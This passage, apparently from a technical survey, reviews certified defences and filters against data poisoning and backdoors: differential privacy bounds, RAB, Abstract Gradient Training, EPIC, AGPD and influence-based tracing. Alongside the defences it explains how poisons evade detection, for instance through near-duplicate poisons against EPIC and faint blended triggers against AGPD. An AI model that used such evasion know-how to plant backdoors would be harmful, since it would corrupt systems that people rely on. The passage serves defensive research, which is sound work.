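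With 10 poisons and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is $e^{-1}$, so at least 37% of the attacker's cost remains. With 500 poisons (1% of CIFAR-10) and $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is $e^{-500} \approx 7\times10^{-218}$, which is too small to guarantee anything.

Protection in the first case is better than it looks from the 37% figure. Ma and colleagues also proved a version for negative costs, which caps the attack's success rate. If a network trained on clean data mistakes the otter for a dog 1% of the time, ten poisons at $\varepsilon=0.1$ can raise that to at most 2.7%. But $\varepsilon=0.1$ is a very strict setting, and even the looser $\varepsilon=1$ noticeably lowered accuracy in the film review experiment.

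DP-SGD protects models much better in practice than the bound can guarantee. At $\varepsilon=8$, a single poison could in theory make a mistake nearly 3,000 times as likely. Yet at that setting DP-SGD almost completely stopped the attack with 67 poisoned film reviews. (The variant that clips the average gradient of a batch has no useful guarantee at the noise levels tested against gradient matching, because one example could in principle reverse the whole clipped gradient.)

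Ma and colleagues found a similar gap when they designed attacks specifically against private training methods. They attacked simple regression models with privacy noise added to either the loss function or the finished model. In one test, the attacker altered up to 100 of 310 patients' records to make a model with $\varepsilon=0.1$ classify a group of ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack met their criterion for success, but the value the attacker was trying to minimise stayed well above the theoretical lower bound. They suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic, because it uses only the definition of privacy and doesn't account for how a particular model learns, and that their attack may not be the best possible.

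### Mixup with noise

DP-InstaHide makes mixup differentially private. It averages $k$ images and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Borgnia and colleagues based it on InstaHide, which hid mixed images behind random masks and which other researchers soon broke.

Their theorem measures the distance between two images by adding up the differences between all their pixel values, and it assumes that no two images are more than 1 apart. Suppose the dataset has $n$ images, training uses $T$ mixtures and the noise has scale $\sigma$. The mixtures are then differentially private with $\delta=0$ and

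$$\varepsilon=T\,\ln\!\Big(1-\frac kn+\frac kn\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\Big)\ \le\ \frac{T}{k\sigma}.$$

(The theorem takes the larger of two expressions, which is always this one.)

The proof bounds how much one image can affect a mixture. A mixture includes any given image with probability $k/n$, and otherwise the image has no effect on it. If the image is included, exchanging it for another moves the average by at most $1/k$. With Laplace noise, such a move changes the probability of any noisy result by a factor of at most $e^{1/(k\sigma)}$. Combining the two cases gives the expression in brackets. For $T$ mixtures the factors multiply, so their logarithms add. A model trained only on these mixtures has the same guarantee because training never uses the original images.

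The experiments on CIFAR-10 used noise scales from 2/255 to 32/255 for each pixel value. The theorem gives a guarantee for four-way mixup at 16/255 only if the images are at most 1 apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be up to 3,072 apart. Scaling the images down to meet this limit shrinks the noise by the same factor. Borgnia and colleagues do not describe this conversion when they plot the guarantee for their noise scales.

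The plot also assumes $T=50{,}000$, or one mixture per training image. Their networks trained for 40 passes, and mixup normally makes new mixtures in each pass, which gives $T=2{,}000{,}000$. The table shows the effect of these choices.

| Largest distance between images | One pass | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with no conversion | $\varepsilon\approx 211$ | $\varepsilon\approx 8{,}400$ |
| 3,072, the possible maximum | $\varepsilon\approx 610$ million | $\varepsilon\approx 24$ billion |

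Even the smallest of these values of $\varepsilon$ gives no useful guarantee against a single poison. Real images seldom differ by as much as the maximum allows, but $\varepsilon$ is still about 1.5 billion after 40 passes when the calculation covers only the changes open to a clean-label attacker, up to 16/255 per pixel value. The experiments also added noise only to the images, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker who changes labels.

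The measured protection was much better than the guarantee. Adding noise of 16/255 to MaxUp cut the success rate of adaptive gradient matching from 20% to zero. Borgnia and colleagues report that the theorem predicted the success of mixup with noise "surprisingly well", but every setting they tested has a meaningless $\varepsilon$, so this can mean at most that settings with a lower $\varepsilon$ also had lower attack success. That pattern could appear even if privacy had nothing to do with it, because more noise and wider mixtures both disturb a poison's gradient. The theorem also doesn't explain why four-way mixup without noise nearly stopped the ordinary attack, since $\varepsilon$ is infinite when no noise is added.

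In the exact expression for the guarantee, $k$-way mixup adds little to noise alone once there is enough noise for the guarantee to be useful. With $\sigma=10$ and one mixture per training image, $\varepsilon$ is 0.105 without mixing and 0.101 with four-way mixing. The difference is small because each mixture depends only a quarter as much on any one image, but that image appears in four times as many mixtures. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that $k$-way mixup makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than noise alone, which is true of the simpler bound, $T/(k\sigma)$, but not of the exact expression at these noise levels.

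They say theory and measurement differ because differential privacy describes the worst case, which rarely occurs in practice. But a guarantee is useful because it covers attacks stronger than the current ones, and this theorem doesn't provide that assurance at the noise levels tested.

### Noise and a majority vote

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) obtains a guarantee by training up to 1,000 models, each on a copy of the training set with different Gaussian noise added to the images. The final prediction for a test image is the class that most of the models predict.

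If the noise is large compared with the attacker's trigger, noisy datasets with and without the trigger look almost alike statistically. The trigger can then shift the share of models that choose each class only slightly. When one class has a clear lead, a small enough trigger can't change the winner. Suppose $r$ training images contain the same trigger $\delta$ (here a pattern of pixel changes, not the privacy parameter). The vote can't change if

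$$\|\delta\|_2\ <\ \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The left side is the trigger's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The right side is the certified radius, which depends on the noise level $\sigma$ and on cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winning class, $p_A$, and the runner-up, $p_B$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Weber and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

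The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\sigma=0.2$. If the estimated shares are 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.26 when one training image contains the trigger and 0.011 when 500 do. Unanimity doesn't help much, because 1,000 unanimous votes are only enough to conclude that the true share is probably above 99.3%, which limits the radius to about $0.49/\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of training images containing the trigger.

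All the triggers in the tests were small, with a length of 0.1, which is equivalent to changing the three colour values of one pixel by about 15/255 each. Even with a unanimous vote, RAB could certify a prediction against at most 24 training images with such a trigger. A gradient matching attacker who may change every pixel value by 16/255 can alter each of 500 images by a length of 3.5, about 160 times the largest radius RAB could certify for that many images.

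The training sets were small too. Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images, which is 50 images for CIFAR-10. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 1% of the data and 200 models. The table shows results for a one-pixel trigger. The last two columns count only triggered test images that had fooled an ordinary model.

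| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model → RAB | Correct under attack, measured | Correct under attack, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.7% → 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% → 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% → 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

RAB could guarantee a correct answer for between one in six and one in four of these images. Activation clustering, which has no guarantee, did better in practice on the digits (64.3%) and ImageNette (44.7%) but worse on CIFAR-10 (31.4%).

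RAB also needs noise at test time, because models trained only on noisy images do poorly on clean ones. For each model, RAB derives a fixed noise pattern from the model's parameters and adds it to every test image. For small triggers on ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. Also training the individual models with differential privacy brought no significant improvement.

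RAB's guarantee compares a vote among models trained on triggered images with a vote among models trained on the same images with the trigger removed but any false labels left in place. RAB can therefore certify that the trigger made no difference even though the false labels may have done harm. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who only changes labels could still succeed.

The test image, including its trigger, is also the same in both votes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* extends the analysis to an attacker who changes both the training data and the test image. It combines the two sources of randomness through their privacy profiles, which give the smallest possible $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. The paper applies this method to DP-SGD and Deep Partition Aggregation, adding noise to the test image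 in both cases. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adapts the idea of adding noise during both training and testing to backdoors in text.

Deep Partition Aggregation, like PATE, trains models on separate parts of the data, but it uses their majority vote directly as the prediction. Each poisoned example affects only one model, so an attacker needs many of them to overturn a large majority. The guarantee therefore holds up to a certain number of poisoned examples, however much the attacker changes each one.

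### Limits on every possible model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, so that no allowed poisoning can push a parameter outside its limits. The method does not need noise or a vote.

The two limits start out equal because the initial parameters are known. For each batch, the method works out the range of outputs the network could give with any parameters inside the current limits, and from that the range of each example's gradient. It then finds the range of the average gradient if the attacker has altered up to $n$ examples in the batch, and uses this range to update the parameter limits.

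At the end, the method checks each test image against every model within the final limits. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction.

An attacker who can replace examples with anything at all could produce an enormous gradient. The method therefore clips every component of each per-sample gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. In a batch of $b$ examples, the upper limit for one component of the average gradient is

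$$\frac1b\left(\sum_{\text{largest } b-n} g_i^{U}+n\kappa\right),$$

where $g_i^U$ is the upper limit for example $i$. The attacker removes the $n$ examples with the smallest upper limits and replaces them with $n$ examples that each contribute $\kappa$. Clipping restricts the attacker's influence here as it does in DP-SGD, but the guarantee involves no probability.

The guarantee applies only to one training run, with fixed initial parameters, data order and settings. The limits are also wider than necessary, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a different set of $n$ examples for each parameter, when a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole network. The excess builds up over training, so Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes over the data to get meaningful results.

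They measured this excess on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The fast method took two seconds and produced parameter ranges whose widths added up to 340. Calculating each range exactly reduced the total to 15 but took 54 minutes.

The experiments on larger tasks used only the fast method. A network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicted household electricity use, and its certified error remained meaningful even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. For handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method took seconds after a standard technique reduced each image to 32 numbers. Deep Partition Aggregation gave stronger guarantees in every case tested, but needed 3,000 models and about 20 hours.

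A third test used a small convolutional network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. The researchers pretrained it without one rare disease, then fine-tuned only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The attacker could tamper with the new scans. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy, so fine-tuning was guaranteed to help, until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. If the attacker could instead change the pixels, altering about 500 scans by more than 0.02 was enough to remove this guarantee.

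Backdoors were much harder to certify, because the attacker can also change the test image. Certified accuracy on triggered scans fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than 2/255, well below the usual bounds of 8/255 and 16/255. The network was vulnerable to changes this small even without poisoned training data. Sosnin and colleagues also certified the fine-tuned layers of a network that steers a car, but they did not test any network as large as ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

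An exact guarantee against a whole attack can be calculated, but so far only for tiny models. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it finds the most harmful attack possible within set limits, and so gives an exact guarantee on the damage. They tested linear models with at most 320 training examples. With 100 examples and up to five flipped labels, they could prove within an hour which attack was the worst. For six or more flipped labels, the solver ran out of time and gave a valid but looser guarantee. Earlier methods based on parameter limits certified 0% accuracy in all the settings tested.

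## Can poisoned examples be found by comparing gradients during training?

These guarantees don't cover a typical gradient matching attack, so a defender may prefer to find and remove the poisoned examples. Filters that look for unusual features miss most of these examples, but they may be detectable from their gradients.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) turned this idea into a filter called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), which removes suspicious images while the network trains. The defender doesn't need clean reference images or knowledge of the target.

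### How EPIC works

The network first trains on all the data for a warm-up of 10 to 30 passes. After that, the program compares the images within each class every second pass in a 40-pass run, or every tenth pass in a 200-pass run.

Comparing full gradients would be slow, so EPIC uses the gradient at the network's last layer, which costs little more to calculate than the loss. The network gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. For an image with label $y$, the loss and its gradient are

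$$\mathcal L=-\ln p_y=-z_y+\ln\sum_k e^{z_k},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbb 1[j=y].$$

The last term is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, so the gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label. If a network with three classes gives a labrador the probabilities 70% dog, 20% otter and 10% cat, its gradient is $(-0.3,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. An otter mislabelled as a dog might get 5%, 90% and 5%, which gives $(-0.95,\,0.9,\,0.05)$.

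All images in a class have the same label, so the label cancels out when the program compares two of them. Comparing gradients within a class at this layer therefore amounts to comparing predictions. (The same is true one step further back, at the features, where the gradient is this vector multiplied by the last layer's weights.)

Yang and colleagues state that the distance between two full gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the last-layer gradients. This can only be approximately true, because two different images with the same label and the same predictions have identical gradients at the last layer but usually have different full gradients.

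The program next chooses a set $S$ of $k$ representative images from each class, so that every image's gradient $g_i$ is close to that of some representative:

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \sum_{i}\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|_2 .$$

The mildest setting, EPIC-0.1, selects 10% of the images, or 500 from a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, and the strongest selects 30%. Finding the best possible set is infeasible, so the program repeatedly adds the image that most reduces the total distance.

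The program then assigns each remaining image to its nearest representative. Most representatives are typical of their class and have a group of images assigned to them. The program may also choose an image unlike all the others, because leaving it out would add a large distance to the total, but no other image is then assigned to it. EPIC removes these isolated representatives, trains on the rest until the next check, and repeats the procedure.

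### Few of the poisons matter

EPIC is based on the finding that an attack may depend on only some of its poisons. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 gradient matching poisons to find the smallest subset responsible for the attack. The attack succeeded with only these "effective" poisons and failed with only the rest. When the victim trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons (40 images) were effective, compared with about 90% for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning.

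They attribute the difference to how much of the target's gradient each poison has to match. In training from scratch, it has to match the gradient over all the network's parameters, and only the few images near a sharp region can do so within the limit on pixel changes. In transfer learning, it has to match only the gradient for the last layer, which has about 5,000 parameters in a ResNet-18, so far more images can serve as poisons.

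The exact percentages are uncertain because a set of 500 images has far too many subsets to test them all. The two figures are also hard to compare, since they come from different attacks as well as different kinds of training. The 90% figure is partly good news for defenders, because if no set smaller than 450 poisons is enough, removing any 51 of the 500 would make the attack fail.

### Why the effective poisons become isolated

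The effective poisons start as different photographs of labradors. During training, the gradient of each one moves from its own starting point towards the gradient of the otter labelled "dog". On the way, it resembles neither the gradients of ordinary dogs nor those of the other effective poisons. The gradients of the ineffective poisons never move that far, and they form larger groups within the dog class.

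Yang and colleagues found that as training went on, the effective poisons' gradients became more similar to the target's, but after a few passes they had little similarity to one another. This happened before the attack succeeded, so there was time for EPIC to remove them. Most of the effective poisons were solitary by the tenth pass when training from scratch, and after a single pass in transfer learning.

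Poisons' gradients can resemble the target's gradient without resembling one another only if the match is loose. If two gradients each make an angle $\theta$ with the target's, the angle between them is at most $2\theta$. Two poisons with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the target (60 degrees) can therefore be up to 120 degrees apart, but at a similarity of 0.9 they can be at most about 52 degrees apart. A more precise attack would make its poisons' gradients more alike, and EPIC might then keep the poisons.

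EPIC can tell apart images that have the same loss but different predictions, unlike a simpler filter that drops the images with the highest loss because they are the hardest for the network to learn. The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. If the network gives two images labelled "dog" a 60% probability of being dogs, they have the same loss, even if the other 40% goes entirely to "otter" for one image and is spread over several animals for the other.

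Many clean images also have a high loss because they are hard to recognise. When Yang and colleagues dropped the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they lost more clean images than with EPIC and still missed many effective poisons. At different stages of training, the effective poisons' features lay among those of the dogs, among those of the target's class or on the boundary between the two. The missed poisons need not contradict the Friendly Noise finding that poisons have an unusually high loss. The attacker's changes can raise an image's loss above that of the original photograph but leave it below that of a difficult clean image.

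### Results

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The first and third rows come from 100 trials each and the others from 20.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 8/255 | whole network, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent, 16/255 | whole network, from scratch | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
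| Feature collision | last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | all layers, fine-tuned | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

EPIC stopped nearly all the targeted attacks, with no loss of accuracy in transfer learning and fine-tuning. When the victim model trained from scratch, errors on clean images roughly doubled, although the paper describes the decrease in accuracy as slight. Clean images of rare things can have isolated gradients too, so EPIC can remove them, and a network trained from scratch needs such images more than one that already has good features.

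A milder setting is often better. In runs of 200 passes, gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time against EPIC-0.1, with clean accuracy at 92.5%. EPIC-0.3 reduced the success rate to 0.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 87.1%. *SAGE* proposes a rival filter that doesn't use gradients. In its experiments, EPIC discarded about 40% of CIFAR-10 but only about 58 of the 500 gradient matching poisons, and the attack still rarely succeeded.

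The result for feature collision is surprising. All its poisons are designed to match the features of the same image, so their gradients should be alike and EPIC should keep them. But the attack succeeded in only eight of 20 trials even without a defence, so perhaps the poisons didn't come close enough to the target to form a group.

EPIC's main advantage over adversarial poisoning, which trains on simulated poisons, is speed. The strongest version of adversarial poisoning and EPIC-0.2 both stopped all 20 gradient matching attacks at a bound of 16/255, with clean accuracy of 88.0% and 89.1% respectively. In a test with the same 40 passes but a bound of 8/255, training took two hours and 26 minutes with adversarial poisoning, 19 minutes with EPIC-0.2 and 15 minutes without a defence.

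The low computing overhead made longer runs practical. These are a harder test, because without a defence gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time after 200 passes through the training data, compared with 25% after 40. In the longer runs, DP-SGD reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, about the same as EPIC-0.1, but left accuracy at only 80.7%.

Yang and colleagues also tried Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet with a network trained from scratch. EPIC reduced the attack's success from 40% to 0%, and accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. Adversarial poisoning also stopped the attack, but accuracy was 53.5% and training took seven times as long. The test had only ten trials, so the undefended attack succeeded just four times.

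### What the theorem covers

The paper's abstract promises "theoretical guarantees for the performance of the model". This refers to a bound on the training loss after $t$ steps:

$$\mathcal L(\theta_t)\ \le\ (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal L(\theta_0)+\frac{2\rho G-\rho^2}{2\mu}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $G$ is the gradient's maximum length, and $\rho$ is the most that removing images changes that length. The constant $\mu$ comes from an assumption that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is high, $\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge\mu\mathcal L$, which Yang and colleagues argue is likely to hold after the warm-up. The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues, and the second accounts for the effect of removing images. If the removals barely change the gradient, the network fits the data almost as well as it would have if no images had been removed.

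The theorem doesn't limit the attack. The loss covers the whole training set, including the poisons, and the target doesn't appear in the bound. If EPIC removed nothing, $\rho$ would be zero and the bound would be at its tightest, but the attack would proceed as if there were no defence. A low training loss doesn't guarantee good accuracy on new images either.

The evidence that EPIC protects against attacks therefore comes from the experiments, and none of them used poisons designed to get past it. Yang and colleagues didn't test such attacks, but they reason that the attacker would have to produce effective poisons with similar gradients throughout training, which would take far too much computation and might weaken the attack. They argue that starting from similar photographs wouldn't be enough, because small differences between images can lead to very different gradients. They leave open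 whether an attacker could search for starting images whose poisons form groups.

An attacker who can add new images may have an easier way to evade EPIC. EPIC removes only images that no other image joins, so the attacker could upload each effective poison twice, with slight differences. Once EPIC has chosen one of the pair as a representative, choosing the other would hardly reduce the total distance, so the other would join the first one's group and both would stay in the training set. An attacker who needs only 40 effective poisons and has a budget of 500 can easily include the copies. The defender could respond by removing near-duplicates or slightly larger groups, at the risk of losing more clean images.

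### Backdoors whose poisons form a group

Patch backdoors with false labels should also get past EPIC, even if the attacker doesn't adapt them to it. Suppose the attacker stamps a patch on airplanes and labels them "cat". Until the network learns the patch, it predicts "airplane" for all of them, so their last-layer gradients are nearly the same. Once it has learned the patch, their gradients are close to zero, like those of ordinary cats. In both cases, each poison has many neighbours.

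Yang and colleagues tested only one backdoor attack, Sleeper Agent, whose poisoned examples don't contain the patch. They describe it as the only backdoor attack with a success rate above single digits on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch. That can't be true of backdoors in general, because simple patches with false labels often succeed more than 90% of the time.

A filter for such backdoors has to look for a compact group instead of isolated images. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this for images with AGPD, described in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, and *GradSentry* (2026) describes a gradient filter for text. AGPD requires a network already trained on the suspect data and at least one known-clean image from each class.

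AGPD uses a different kind of gradient from EPIC. It measures how the score for an image's labelled class changes with the outputs of one of the network's inner layers. The network may classify both a real cat and an airplane with a patch as cats, but it uses different evidence for each, so the gradients point in different directions. In Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of the paper, these gradients separated poisons from clean images more clearly than the layer's outputs did. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation for a BadNets patch was 0.66 with gradients and 0.53 with outputs.

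For each class, the program takes a clean image as a reference and finds the image whose gradient points furthest away from it. It then calculates a score for the class:

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos\theta_i^{\text{ref}}-\cos\theta_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2}.$$

The first angle is between image $i$'s gradient and the gradient of the reference, and the second is between image $i$'s gradient and that of the furthest image. In a clean class, the gradients point in roughly the same direction, so the two cosines are similar and the score is low. In the attacker's class, the gradients of the clean images cluster around one direction and those of the poisoned images around another, so the score is high. AGPD flags classes whose scores stand out from the rest.

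Within a flagged class, the method removes the images that lie much closer to the furthest image than to the reference, finds a new furthest image, and repeats this until none are left. It then goes back to the round in which the distribution of the remaining images' scores settled, and treats the images removed before that point as poisons.

Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD on twelve backdoors on CIFAR-10, mostly with 10% of the images poisoned. It found 96.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly removed 0.2% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet it found 99.9% of the poisoned images. The next best of the eight other filters they tried found 77% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on Tiny ImageNet, and wrongly removed about a third of the clean images.

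A defence can detect most poisoned images and still leave a working backdoor. Against BadNets, AGPD found 90% of 5,000 patched images and missed about 500, which is as many as an entire attack usually uses. The missed images may be the least harmful, but we can't tell from the detection rate alone.

### Attacks on the activation-gradient filter

Yuan and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks. In one, the attacker mislabels up to 1,000 clean images to blur the difference between the two groups, but AGPD still found at least 99.8% of the poisons. In the other, the attacker faintly blends the trigger into images that already belong to the target class, so that the poisons' gradients stay close to those of clean images. The stronger version of this attack succeeded 88% of the time, and AGPD found none of the poisons because it never flagged the target class.

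Detection rose to nearly 100% when the filter averaged over the 200 furthest images instead of using only one. This change also raised detection from zero to nearly complete for a weaker version of the blend, which had 51% attack success, but the filter then removed 11% of the clean images. At the faintest setting, the improved filter found no poisoned images, although the attack succeeded only 12% of the time.

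The formula may explain why a single furthest image is unreliable. Suppose every gradient in a clean class points the same way except for that of one odd image. That image becomes the furthest one, and the difference between the two cosines is equally large for every image in the class. The clean class therefore scores as high as it would if half of its images were poisons.

AGPD did much worse in later tests by a different group. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, compared it with their own filter, which uses features instead of gradients. They mostly poisoned 1% to 5% of the data and gave AGPD 30 clean images per class. On average, AGPD found 71% of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10, 43% on CIFAR-100 and 64% on Tiny ImageNet.

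AGPD's results varied widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10, it found between 71% and 99% of the poisons in each of the eight attacks with false labels, but none in three of the four clean-label attacks. On the other two datasets, it usually found either nearly all the poisons or almost none. For the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, it found every poison in Yuan and colleagues' test, where 10% of the data was poisoned, but none in the *SCR* test, where 1% was.

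These all-or-nothing results suggest that AGPD fails mainly at choosing which class to inspect. In two of the clean-label attacks it missed completely, AGPD removed 16% and 18% of the clean images in CIFAR-10. That is more than the whole target class, so it must have removed images from classes the attacker hadn't touched.

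## Can poisoned examples be traced from one misclassified input?

Defenders using EPIC or AGPD have to look for poisons without knowing the attacker's goal. Once someone notices that the network labels a particular otter as a dog, the defender can search specifically for the training examples that led to that label. The direct test would be to remove each example in turn, retrain, and see whether the label changes. For CIFAR-10 that means training 50,000 networks, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that such retraining is usually infeasible. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, instead estimate the effect of removing each example from the gradients of one trained network.

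### The influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. If the defender now gives one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters shift by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. The loss on a test input changes in proportion to that shift, which leads to the definition in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

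$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The last factor is the training example's gradient, which determines how the example pushes on the parameters. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the training loss. It converts that push into a movement, which is large in directions where the loss curves little and small where it curves sharply. The first factor is the gradient for the test input, labelled with the network's own answer (the otter as "dog"), and it determines how a change in the parameters would affect the network's confidence in that answer.

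Removing a training example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$. If removing a labrador image would raise the loss for classifying an otter as a dog, the labrador image supports the mistake. The scores discussed below have the opposite sign to the formula, so that examples supporting the mistake score high.

Poisons made by gradient matching should, in principle, be easy to trace because the attacker aligns the poisons' gradients with the target's gradient, and an influence score measures that same alignment, apart from its Hessian term.

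### Why the simple version fails

For a ResNet-18, the Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries, one for every pair of parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that the Hessian of a neural network generally has no inverse, and that even approximations take a lot of computation for large networks. EK-FAC is a widely used approximation. TracIn leaves out the Hessian and adds up the products of the two gradients at several checkpoints saved during training.

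Influence estimates can also be badly wrong. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate in shallow networks, often erroneous in deep ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, the training settings and the test input. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined those experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) because they thought the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

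Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that standard influence estimators can miss the training examples responsible for a prediction. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 pictures, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an airplane. Networks trained without the added zeros were close to guessing when shown a new zero, so the 150 examples were clearly responsible. Yet none of the four standard estimators reliably ranked zeros among the five most influential examples, and the influence function ranked frogs highest.

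This happens because an example's gradient shrinks along with its loss. If the network classifies a zero as an "airplane" with 99.99% confidence, the entries of the last-layer gradient (predicted probabilities minus label) are about 0.0001. For a blurry airplane that it classifies correctly with 70% confidence, they are 0.3, or 3,000 times larger. The blurry airplane can therefore outrank the zero even if its gradient is hardly related to the test input's. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

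Poisons that resemble one another are especially affected, because each helps the network learn the others. Removing one of 150 zeros would change very little, so even a perfect estimate of each example's effect could miss a group whose combined effect is decisive.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, assumes the opposite, that poisons need large parameter updates to take effect. It therefore selects the 20% of examples with the largest absolute influence for further checks. Both views can be right at different times because, as Hong and colleagues found, patched images have large gradients only until the network has learned the patch. The summarisation defence calculates influence after fine-tuning, when the poisons' gradients may already have shrunk.

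### Comparing directions only

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing every gradient $g$ by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;\frac{g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z_{\text{test}})}{\|g_t(z)\|\,\|g_t(z_{\text{test}})\|}.$$

The sum is over points saved during training, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $b$ is the batch size. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so an example scores high if it repeatedly pushed the network towards the test input's label, even if each push was small. In the experiment with zeros, the five highest-ranked examples were now consistently zeros.

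A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one test, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient, so without this step they could obscure the other layers' contributions.

The same scores can help find the target. For an ordinary test input, the scores of all the training examples roughly follow a bell curve. For the attacker's target, a small group of examples scores far above the rest. The program measures each example's distance from the median, divides it by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort, and ranks the test inputs by how extreme their top few examples are. The defender doesn't need to know which input the attacker chose, but it must be among those examined.

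The program then removes the training examples with extreme scores for the suspected target, retrains the network, and repeats this until the target no longer gets the attacker's label. The table shows results for GAS when the target is known.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Attack success before | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
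| Backdoor, burst of noise in spoken digits | about 1% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 points |
| Backdoor, faint trigger in CIFAR-10 images | 1.5% | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Targeted poisoning of film reviews | 0.07% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Convex Polytope, CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 points |

Attack success on the analysed target fell to zero in every case because the procedure keeps running until that happens. Its effect on other triggered inputs is therefore better evidence of how well it works. After the procedure was run on a single target, the speech backdoor succeeded on 4.7% of all triggered recordings, and the image backdoor on 11.9% of all triggered images.

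Normalisation made a large difference on the film reviews. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean example. Over eight target reviews, the influence function scored at most 0.007, TracIn's best variant between 0.009 and 0.63, and GAS at least 0.985. The method also found the targets almost perfectly for the two backdoors and the film reviews, and usually ranked the Convex Polytope target first.

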